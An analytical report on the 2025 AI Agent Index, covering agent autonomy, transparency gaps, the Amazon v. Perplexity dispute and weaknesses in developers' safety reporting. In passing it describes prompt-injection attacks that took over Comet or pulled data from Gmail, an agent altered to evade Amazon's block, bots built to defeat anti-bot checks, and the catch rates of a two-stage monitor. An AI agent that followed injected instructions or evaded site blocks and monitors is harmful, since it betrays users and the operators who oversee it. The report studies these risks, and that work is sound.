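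The cells also contain very little of the evidence. The field for internal evaluations should list the procedures, the results, and whether the tests covered the agent or only the model. For Claude Code, the annotators wrote only that the system card has a section on agentic misuse, and they repeated this under types of risk, so readers have to open the card to find any refusal rates. Since one document is the source for half the safety cells, the number of filled cells is a poor measure of how much testing a developer has done.

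### How good the checks are

The 37 discrepancies amount to 2.7% of all cells, but this does not show that two researchers working independently would agree 97% of the time. To measure that, two people would have to fill in the same blank cells without seeing each other's answers. The reviewers instead checked cells that someone had already filled in, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to arrive at the same one alone. GPT-5.2's checks had the same problem, because its prompts included the current annotation.

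An overall rate also mixes easy cells with hard ones. People are unlikely to disagree about an agent's name or website, but "sandboxing" and "third-party testing" require judgement. Staufer and colleagues don't report which fields the 37 discrepancies came from. If all of them were in the eight safety fields, the discrepancy rate for those fields would be about 15%. They also don't report how many cells changed after the check by GPT-5.2 or the developers' comments. These checks seem to have missed some errors, since the third-party testing cell for Claude Code still cites a test of models.

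Developers could have caught errors that the annotators and a web search would miss, but few took part. Only 23% of companies responded in any form, and the team received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. The Index's 30 agents come from 22 developers, so 23% could mean five companies or the makers of seven agents. The team incorporated the comments, but because the correspondence is confidential, readers can't tell which entries the comments improved.

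Casper and colleagues had a response rate of 36% a year earlier. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the first edition's broader criteria, which let in agents from academic research groups, who often replied. This is plausible, since academic projects made up 18 of the 67 systems in the first edition. If each system counts as one request and about 70% of the academics replied, the response rate among companies would have been roughly 23% in both years. Neither paper gives separate rates for companies and academics, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is consistent with the overall rates.

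Timing may also have contributed. Casper's team contacted developers over several months, as it finished each draft, while Staufer's team gave every company the same four weeks across Christmas and New Year.

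## What do the catalogues show about autonomy, tools and conduct?

Most of the blank cells in the second edition concern safety or how agents interact with people and websites. The entries on autonomy and tools are more complete, probably because developers want customers to know what a product can do. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues sort the 30 agents into three types by main use. The autonomy levels run from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user can only watch.

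| Type | Agents | Usual autonomy | What the agents typically act on | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 | Files, a terminal or a remote browser, depending on the product | Claude, ChatGPT Agent, Manus |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | Web pages, or the screen of a phone or computer | Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 once deployed | Business records and company software | HubSpot Breeze, Microsoft Copilot Studio |

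### How much each type does alone

The chat range fits ordinary assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, but it doesn't fit every chat agent. The Index classes Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent as chat agents, and both reach L4. Staufer and colleagues put "deep research" modes at L3 to L5. A user can type into the same box and get either text or a series of actions on live websites, and may not realise beforehand which to expect.

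Browser agents leave less room for supervision. With Perplexity's Comet and an agent called Browser Use, the user submits a request and can't easily steer the work until the agent finishes. The paper counts these as two of the five browser agents, but the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use under enterprise. With so few agents, reclassifying one product cuts the share from 40% to 20%, so percentages for browser agents are not very informative.

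Enterprise agents have two ratings, one for when they are designed and one for when they run. An employee first designs the agent, often by drawing a workflow on a visual canvas (8 of the 13 platforms work this way). A new email or a changed database entry can then start the agent with nobody present. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose agents often run like this, including Glean, n8n and Copilot Studio. People still make decisions in such a system, but in advance. For example, whoever builds an agent to answer complaints has to decide what it may promise before seeing any of them.

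The types also differ in what a mistake can affect. All five browser agents click, type and navigate, so they can attempt most things a person could do on a website, including sites with no ties to the developer. Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms connect to customer-management systems and update their records. An agent that works only within such records, as HubSpot's Breeze mostly does, is less likely to harm outsiders, although a company could still lose a lot of data. Four agents edit files and run programs through a command line. Chinese developers more often build agents that operate a phone or a whole computer.

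Casper and colleagues found that 74.6% of the 67 systems in the 2024 edition specialised in software engineering or computer use. In the 2025 edition, the most common advertised uses were research and summarising information (12 of 30) and automating business processes (11 of 30). This difference doesn't establish that agents moved from programming to office work, because the second edition excluded coding-only tools and admitted the agent-building kits that the first had mostly left out. Measuring a real shift would require applying the same criteria to both years' products.

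### Approval, records and stopping

Developers mostly base approval requirements on how risky they think an action is. Staufer and colleagues describe three command-line agents that ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents that ask only at steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Opera Neon, have a "watch mode" in which the user supervises critical actions live.

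Selective approval reduces the number of prompts users see, but it works only if the developer has correctly identified the risky steps. An agent that stops before payments might not stop before emailing a confidential document to the wrong person. Defaults can also change soon after a catalogue records them, as when Claude Code moved to automated checks in August 2026.

Records of what an agent did are fairly common. Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions and the model's reasoning, and six show a summary of the reasoning without the individual tool calls. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether a customer can inspect a single run. This gap matters because someone using a chat agent can watch it work, but a company whose agent updated 300 records overnight depends on the log.

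Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four run autonomously but have none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx Orchestrate and n8n. MobileAgent and n8n have published code, so a person running either on their own machine can still shut down the program, though this may leave a task half done. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a firm with one faulty invoicing agent might also have to switch off the agents answering its customers.

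### Shared models and shared tools

Staufer and colleagues say that nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. "Nearly all" is a little strong, since they also say that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China. Another ten come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic themselves. The remaining agents, about half the Index, come from developers that depend on another company's model.

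Because of this dependence, a price rise or outage at OpenAI harms many products at once. A safety regression could do the same. If an update made a GPT model more likely to follow instructions hidden in web pages, every agent using that model would be more vulnerable to such attacks unless its scaffolding caught them.

The same concentration makes testing easier, because evaluators can learn something about many products by studying a handful of models. If a model does badly on a test, every product built on it is worth checking for the same weakness. Those products may still have problems even if the model does well, because scaffolding substantially changed some models' behaviour in Huyut's and Gringras's experiments. But if a model goes offline, any agent that depends on it stops working, whatever its scaffolding does.

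Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers choose among models from different providers. This choice gives customers some protection from price rises and outages. It is less useful as a safety measure, because swapping the model changes the agent, and the customer may not have tested the agent with the new model.

Developers have also converged on MCP as a way to connect tools. Twenty agents support it, including 12 of the 13 enterprise platforms. Only six, all of them enterprise platforms, support the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol for communication between agents. These figures don't show whether customers use the protocols, and Staufer and colleagues note that developers often promote their own connectors over open MCP servers. A common standard also doesn't make the tools themselves reliable, and developers have little control over what an outside tool sends back.

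### Telling people and websites

For 21 of the 30 agents, the annotators found no documented default for telling users or other people that they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues summarise this as most agents not disclosing their AI nature by default, but documentation alone cannot show that. Disclosure matters much more for a sales agent that could email thousands of people than for a coding agent that may never contact anyone but its user.

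Enterprise developers generally leave it to customers to disclose the use of AI, but customers may not know they have this responsibility or may prefer not to mention the AI. Where a rule exists, it may apply to users rather than to the software. For example, the Claude Code entry cites Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids using Claude to convince someone that they are talking to a human, but this doesn't establish that the agent tells people it is an AI.

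Website operators have a harder problem, because they see only the requests that reach their servers. Each request normally carries a "user-agent string", a short text naming the browser or program that sent it, and comes from a numerical internet address. Agents from seven developers have published, stable strings and address ranges that a site can check. Six agents instead use strings resembling Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like ordinary visitors. A home address can be genuine, since an agent running on someone's laptop at home does connect from there. The Chrome-like string is more misleading, because it gives no sign that software is choosing the clicks.

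Strings are also easy to copy, so a scraper could pretend to be a well-known agent. OpenAI addresses this by adding a digital signature to each of ChatGPT Agent's requests. It creates the signature with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which websites can use to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents to sign its requests.

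A signature establishes where a request came from, but not whether the user wanted that purchase. It also gives site operators a reliable way to block agents. That may be one reason other developers had not followed OpenAI, because an agent that identifies itself can lose access it would have kept if disguised.

### Must a user's agent obey rules written for crawlers?

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages not to visit. They wrote these instructions mainly for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk for search engines or, more recently, for training AI. The instructions are advisory, so a program can ignore them.

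The developers of six of the 30 agents say their crawlers respect robots.txt. That promise may not cover an agent that opens a page at a user's request, which is the case companies disagree about. For 16 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles meant to tell people from software) or methods of access. Browser Use's developer advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

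Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". By this reasoning, a shopper who may ask a friend to look up the price of a kettle may also ask software to do it, and a rule against bulk copying doesn't apply to one person's errand. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also compared its assistant in court with Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display a page, and that Perplexity itself had described its product as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

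Amazon holds that a business can decide which intermediaries it deals with. In August 2025 it changed its robots.txt file to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) also objected that Comet didn't let shoppers add a product to an existing delivery, and that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon argued that Perplexity was interfering with its efforts to manage such risks by hiding the agent.

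Perplexity told reporters that users' credentials stay on their own devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both companies have money at stake. Amazon is developing its own shopping agents, including Buy For Me, which buys goods from other companies' websites.

Perplexity's analogy is fairly persuasive on whether robots.txt should apply. The file doesn't distinguish between a company copying a million pages and a customer opening one, and site owners who wrote rules against mass copying may not object to the customer. The analogy is much weaker as a defence of concealment, because a human assistant who phones a shop can be expected to say whom they are calling for. But the two issues are hard to separate in practice, because a shop that can recognise agents can also turn them away. Anthropic is more cautious than Perplexity and says that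 its web bots, including Claude-User, honour robots.txt and don't try to get around CAPTCHAs.

Staufer and colleagues suggest that sites could use lists of agents they have agreed to admit, or cryptographic proof of identity. Either would let a site treat some agents differently from others, but would leave open who should decide when the user wants an agent admitted and the site does not.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

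The best-known lawsuit over this question concerns password-protected customer accounts and anti-hacking laws, not robots.txt. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet assistant on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity had also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

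Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Amazon could rely on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge reasoned that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'.

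The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the reasoning depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's computer. When the shopper asks for something, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, and the browser then contacts Amazon. The judges held that the law punishes a person who enters a computer system, and that the user "accessed" Amazon, because software is not a person and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

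The ruling concerned a temporary order, so the judges assessed only who was likely to win and did not establish a general right to send an agent anywhere. They left open claims based on contracts or terms of service. They also said the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly.

That last limit may affect ChatGPT Agent, which works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so its requests presumably don't pass through the user's machine. On Cooley's reading, such a design carries more legal risk than Comet's. ChatGPT Agent may therefore have less protection under this ruling than Comet, even though it was the only agent in the Index that proved its identity to websites and Comet's developer declined to identify its agent.

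Civil-liberties groups had worried about the opposite outcome. Their brief, described in Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), argued that Amazon's interpretation of the hacking laws would discourage public-interest journalism and research. If the law made access depend on a website's permission, people using automated tools to investigate that website would need its permission too.

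Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relied on contract law rather than hacking law, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. The hacking claims might also become stronger again if Amazon can show that those servers do more than the judges believed.

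Amazon had meanwhile started blocking Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, after the Index's cutoff. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. Constantin reports that Meta had refused Amazon's request to have its shop removed from Muse.

People who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a message saying that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon's most obvious claim under those conditions is against the shopper who accepted them. To use them against Meta or Perplexity, Amazon may have to show that the developer also accepted them or is legally responsible for its users' breach.

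## What safety information do developers leave out?

Developers most often leave out test results. Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the second edition, and no information about third-party testing for 23. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

### Where the gaps are

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists no information in 227 of its 1,350 cells. If those include the 135 safety gaps, the safety fields account for 59% of the gaps, though they make up 18% of the cells. In that case, 92 of the other 1,110 cells (8%) are empty, and a safety cell is nearly seven times as likely to be empty as any other.

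The total of 227 may include some confirmed absences, while the safety chart refers only to fields with no information found. If the safety count leaves out confirmed absences, safety fields make up more than 59% of the 227.

Some of the gaps mean only that nobody has reported a problem with the agent. The only empty safety cell in the AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT Agent is the one for known incidents. Staufer and colleagues list only Claude Code as having information in every safety field, so they must have counted ChatGPT Agent's lack of reported incidents as missing information. Eight agents have known incidents, so up to 22 of the 135 gaps may be for agents with no reported problems. Without the incident field, about 54% of the cells would still be empty, so the overall finding changes little.

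| Type of agent | Empty safety cells | Share | Agents made by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enterprise | 69 of 104 | 66% | 2 of 13 |
| Browser | 24 of 40 | 60% | 1 of 5 |
| Chat | 42 of 96 | 44% | 7 of 12 |
| All | 135 of 240 | 56% | 10 of 30 |

Chat agents look more transparent than enterprise agents, but the difference may have more to do with the developer than with the type of agent. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi account for 14 of the 42 gaps among chat agents. Claude Code, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Agent have two in total.

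Casper and colleagues found even less safety information for the first edition. Of its 67 systems, they found a public safety policy for 13, internal safety evaluations for 5 and external ones for 6, while 47 had public documentation and 33 had released code. Five systems in each edition had internal safety results. Their share rose from 7% to 17% only because the second list was shorter, so the rise is not evidence that developers became more open.

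The counts stop at the end of 2025, so they don't show whether consumer agents launched since then, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, came with safety reports.

### What developers do publish

| Safety field | Findings for the 30 agents |
| --- | --- |
| Guardrails | None documented for 9 |
| Sandboxing | Documented for 9 |
| Types of risk evaluated | No overall count |
| Internal safety evaluations | No results for 25 |
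| Third-party testing | No information for 23 |
| Benchmarks | Capability results for 9 |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure | In place for 18 |
| Known incidents | Reported for 8 |

Developers are more willing to describe a safeguard than to report how well it works. Eight consumer agents have documented limits on their tools and permissions, and seven have documented defences against prompt injection. Developers of platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, mostly offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. For seven of the 13 enterprise platforms, developers describe guardrails that customers can set up but no sandboxing.

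These counts don't quite fit the total of 135. They imply 133 gaps in seven of the fields, which leaves only two for the types of risk evaluated. That seems too few, because Staufer and colleagues also write that most agents have no evaluation information. The most likely explanation is that some cells contain text but not the information the researchers were counting. For example, a sandboxing cell might mention where an agent runs without describing any isolation. If that explanation is right, the total of 135 understates how much evidence is missing.

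The figures on third-party testing have a similar problem. If 23 agents have no information, the other seven should have some, but the paper names only Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The list omits ChatGPT Agent, although its entry records tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

Ordinary ChatGPT is on the list because of tests on its underlying model. Its AI Agent Index entry names four outside testers (SecureBio, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR), all taken from the GPT-5 system card. Someone comparing this entry with the one for the agent that can fill a shopping cart could conclude that outsiders had examined the chatbot more thoroughly. The annotation guide was meant to prevent this by excluding tests of a model alone.

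### Seven, four or two system cards

Staufer and colleagues give three different counts of system cards, and each seems to use a stricter test than the last.

Seven agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. This count seems to include cards mainly about the underlying model. Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) have what the paper calls agent-specific system cards, meaning that the developer tested the agentic set-up. Only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a card dedicated to the agent.

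Four is the most useful of these numbers for someone who wants to know whether a developer has published tests of an agent, wherever the results appear. But that count includes Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which is not among the 30 agents listed on the AI Agent Index website. The list includes only Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. Without Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, three of the listed products have agent-specific evidence, and one of them, ChatGPT Agent, has its own card.

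The AI Agent Index website also reports that 4 of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose agentic safety evaluations. These are the same four agents, so the missing Gemini product affects this figure too.

### Three products compared

Staufer and colleagues examine one agent of each type in more detail. All three have some published safety material, but it covers very different things.

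| | ChatGPT Agent | Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | OpenAI's own | Annotators unsure | OpenAI's |
| Main guardrails | Training against prompt injection and harmful tasks | Defences against prompt injection | A protection layer called PurpleLlama, tool permissions and user roles |
| Isolation | A virtual computer hosted by OpenAI | None found | Acts mostly on company data |
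| Safety test results | In a system card | None found | None published from its penetration test |
| Outside testers | SecureBio | None found | PacketLabs |
| Compliance | Unsure, probably the same as ChatGPT | SOC 2, GDPR, PCI | SOC 2, GDPR, HIPAA |

OpenAI published the ChatGPT Agent system card on 17 July 2025, the day the agent launched. It covers prompt injection, hallucination, bias, cyber misuse, autonomy, and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

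Published numbers let outsiders see where a product is weak. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, red-teaming raised the agent's score for resisting irrelevant instructions in its visual browser from 82% to 95%, but its score against active attempts to steal data rose only from 58% to 67%. VentureBeat also describes a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier catches 96% of suspicious content and a reasoning model then catches 84% of the real threats in what the classifier flagged. If both stages must flag a threat for it to be caught, the monitor catches about 81% of threats.

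The outside testing in the Index entry covers only biology, while the prompt-injection tests used OpenAI's internal datasets. Someone who gives the agent access to their email probably has more to fear from a malicious web page than from a biological weapon, so there is less independent evidence about the risk that matters more to them. The tests may also be out of date, because OpenAI's card covers a model in the o3 family, while the Index entry lists GPT-5.1 and other later models as the ones available.

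The entry also leaves out some testing. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. The work was not tied to one launch, which may be why the annotators did not record it under this product.

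The AI Agent Index's entry for Perplexity's Comet browser contains no information on sandboxing, internal evaluations, third-party testing or benchmarks, and the annotators found no company safety framework. Perplexity has published research on stopping prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no account of how Comet itself performed. Meanwhile, outsiders had found several weaknesses in Comet. Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could take control of the assistant, and other researchers found a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer.

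Perplexity had paid for outside testing before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt-injection techniques that the security firm could use to extract private information from a user's Gmail. Trail of Bits published the work on 20 February 2026, seven months after Comet's release and the same day that the University of Cambridge announced the Index. The annotators' "None found" was therefore an accurate description of the public record at the cutoff.

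The Index may also be out of date on Comet's approval steps. Staufer and colleagues contrast Comet with ChatGPT Agent because Comet carries on without asking, and the annotators noted that they had not encountered an approval request. But in November 2025, India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI) reported in *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* that users could now require Comet to get explicit permission before logging in or completing a purchase. If this second-hand account is right, the two products were more alike by the end of the year than the paper suggests.

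HubSpot's safety material for Breeze is mostly about security and compliance. The trust-centre page *Breeze Agents* lists three frameworks under security controls: the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and two guides to language-model security from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. These can help a developer decide what to check, but a buyer can't learn from them how often attacks on Breeze succeed.

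The penetration test by PacketLabs, a security firm, should be more informative, but Staufer and colleagues found neither its methods nor its results. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* claims that the test found prompt injection "not fully remediated". Adversa AI is a security vendor, so HubSpot or PacketLabs needs to confirm its account. If it is correct, HubSpot left out the result that customers most needed.

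On its product page, HubSpot promises "clear guardrails, approvals, and visibility every step of the way". This promise holds for the default settings, but not for agents that a customer sets to start automatically and work without approval.

### Why the gaps exist

Staufer and colleagues attribute much of the problem to divided control. OpenAI can test the model inside Breeze, but it doesn't know which records a HubSpot customer will connect or what the customer will ask the agent to do. HubSpot controls the templates and tools but not the model. The customer knows what the agent is for but can't inspect the model. Each company can reasonably regard part of the testing as someone else's job, so nobody may ever test the finished agent.

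This explanation fits the enterprise platforms fairly well, but it doesn't explain why companies that control almost every part of their agents also leave gaps. OpenAI makes the model and the scaffolding for all five of its agents in the Index, yet only two of them, ChatGPT Agent and Codex, are among the four agents with agent-specific system cards. Its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, doesn't have one, although browser agents are among the most autonomous in the Index.

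Divided control is also a weaker excuse when a platform sells ready-made agents. The software-review site G2 ran HubSpot's Breeze Customer Agent through 50 customer-service tasks four times. The agent passed 18.5 tasks on average, and an AI judge scored its policy compliance at 69%. These results measure service quality more than safety, and other companies' customers would ask different things. But if a review site can run a standard test on the finished agent, HubSpot could run one too and publish the results.

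The second cause is that many buyers accept security certification, and developers supply what buyers ask for. Staufer and colleagues found compliance standards documented for 25 of the 30 agents, and internal safety results for 5. The most common standards include SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security.

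General compliance audits are useful, especially for an agent that handles customer records, but they mostly concern the company's systems and procedures. An auditor can confirm that only authorised staff can open a database without checking whether the agent would email its contents to a stranger who hid an instruction in a support ticket. For this reason, the Index's field for third-party testing excludes these audits.

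Developers also have weak incentives to publish safety results. If a company releases a 67% score against data theft, rivals and journalists can quote it and it might help attackers, whereas releasing nothing leaves the same empty cell in the catalogue as never running the test. Staufer and colleagues describe the pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level frameworks but only selected evidence. They found references to a safety framework for 15 agents, but internal results for only five.

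The evidence about developers' motives is indirect. The researchers emailed developers to ask for corrections but did not ask why information was missing, so nobody knows how many companies kept results private and how many had none. The case of Comet suggests that timing matters too, since a developer may want to fix a weakness before anyone describes it in public.

Measured results are scarce for capabilities as well as safety. Developers have published capability benchmarks for only nine agents and internal safety results for five. The University of Cambridge announced that developers share plenty of data on what their agents can do, which is true of features and advertised uses but not of measured results. Part of the safety gap therefore reflects a wider reluctance, or inability, to publish measurements of agents.

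### American and Chinese developers

Twenty-one of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies incorporated in China. Staufer and colleagues write that only one of the five Chinese agents, the one from Z.ai, has a documented safety framework.

The chart that accompanies this finding appears to show safety frameworks for 40% of the Chinese agents, or two of the five, and 76% of the American ones, or 16 of 21. If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least as large as one in five against 16 in 21 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. For two in five, the figure is about 30%. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on a single company, and the paper is inconsistent about whether that company has a framework.

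The American figure also counts some frameworks several times. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for ten of the 21 American agents, and each company's framework covers all its products. If all ten are among the 16 agents with a framework, only six of the other 11 American agents have one. That is still a higher share than among the Chinese agents, but the gap is much smaller.

The gap between Chinese and American agents is wider for compliance standards, which the researchers found for one of the five Chinese agents and 20 of the 21 American ones. Some of these standards matter mainly to American buyers. For example, a company selling to customers in China has little reason to apply to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

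Language is probably not the main explanation, because two native Chinese speakers checked the coverage, including frameworks published only in Mandarin. However, Staufer and colleagues caution that the Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

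## What can be inferred from developers' own documents?

Most entries in the Index rest on what developers have written about their own products. Anthropic's documentation, for example, is good evidence of how Anthropic describes Claude Code, but weaker evidence of how Claude Code behaves. Five mistakes are easy to make when inferring a product's behavior from its documentation: assuming that an undocumented feature doesn't exist, that a stated policy is followed in practice, that a test of the model is a test of the agent, that a score reported without supporting detail is evidence, and that an old document describes the current product.

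### Silence, policies and tests of something else

The AI Agent Index entry for Perplexity's Comet has "None found" under third-party testing. Trail of Bits had tested the browser by attacking it before its launch, and published the work later, so the entry could easily mislead readers into thinking that nobody outside Perplexity had tested Comet.

Developers' policies are usually written in the present tense, so readers can easily mistake them for descriptions of what the systems do. The Claude Code entry in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* quotes Anthropic's promise that its web bots honour robots.txt, then adds that site operators have reported very heavy crawling and, in some cases, bots that seemed to ignore their preferences until new rules took effect. Both accounts could be true, since a company can adopt a policy sincerely and still run a crawler that is slow to detect changes to a robots.txt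 file. Site owners can learn from the policy what Anthropic has committed to, but their server logs are better evidence of what the bots did.

The same entry lists third-party testing for Claude Code based on a Gray Swan benchmark of models. A model's result can understate or overstate the agent's safety. Anthropic's added instructions made Opus 4.5 refuse far more malicious coding requests, so the bare model's score would have understated the finished product's safety. Scaffolding that gives a model broad permissions could make an agent less safe than its model's score suggests.

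### Results without methods

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included a virology test in which the model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with a single correct answer to each question, on which o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. Taken alone, those scores suggest that o3 was no more capable, and no more dangerous, in this area. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier, single-answer version may have reached its ceiling.

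OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so this doesn't look like concealment. A reader would still have needed to know that the format mattered. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemistry and biology scores with those of older Gemini models, but not with human experts' scores. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

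Reed and colleagues checked these two reports and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports contained sample questions, a full account of how the testers had tried to bring out the models' abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. For any single test, the o3 report fully or partly met at most 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

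These three reports were among the most detailed available at the time, so the average report was probably worse. But STREAM came out after all three, so the companies could not have followed its checklist.

Wider surveys also find that developers report scores more often than methods. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards (short documents describing a model) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with a few basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases.

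For 180 pairs of models and benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. The zero may partly reflect the collection process, which draws heavily on leaderboards and evaluation logs and could miss a setting that a developer mentioned in a long PDF. The missing settings matter more because different testers often get different results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Readers can rarely compare developers' scores with outsiders', because 98.2% of all pairs in the study had results from only one party.

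The problem applies to safety scores too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that a model's score depends on the test protocol. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. It gives the example "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts". To interpret that claim, a reader needs the prompts, the rules for judging a refusal, the scoring rubric and the exact model version.

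### Updated products and updated documents

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent covers an older model than the ones the agent ran on by the end of 2025. The old results may still hold, but somebody has to check, because a new model can change a safety result even if the rest of the product stays the same. Opus 4.5 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 4.1 with the same added instructions, but a newer model won't always do better.

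Developers can also change a document without changing its name. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu found that developers had replaced nine files at the same web address or under the same version label, and that two of the replacements materially changed the commitments. Two people citing "version 2" of a framework could therefore be referring to different commitments.

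Even when developers announce a new version, they often leave out part of what changed. Zhu compared successive versions and checked each material change against the developer's account of the revision. Developers omitted 30% of the 392 changes entirely, and for another 34% they mentioned the general area but not the specific change or its direction. Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of changes weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment. Developers were less likely to identify a weakening clearly than a strengthening.

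The 30% figure is more reliable than the 34%, because the coding disagreements were mostly about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, which affects the 34% much more. Language models did much of the coding, Zhu settled the disagreements, and no second person checked the results independently.

### Selective disclosure and safetywashing

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false by choosing what to publish. Researchers who study corporate environmental claims call this selective disclosure. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, define it as disproportionately revealing good or harmless results to obscure less impressive overall performance.

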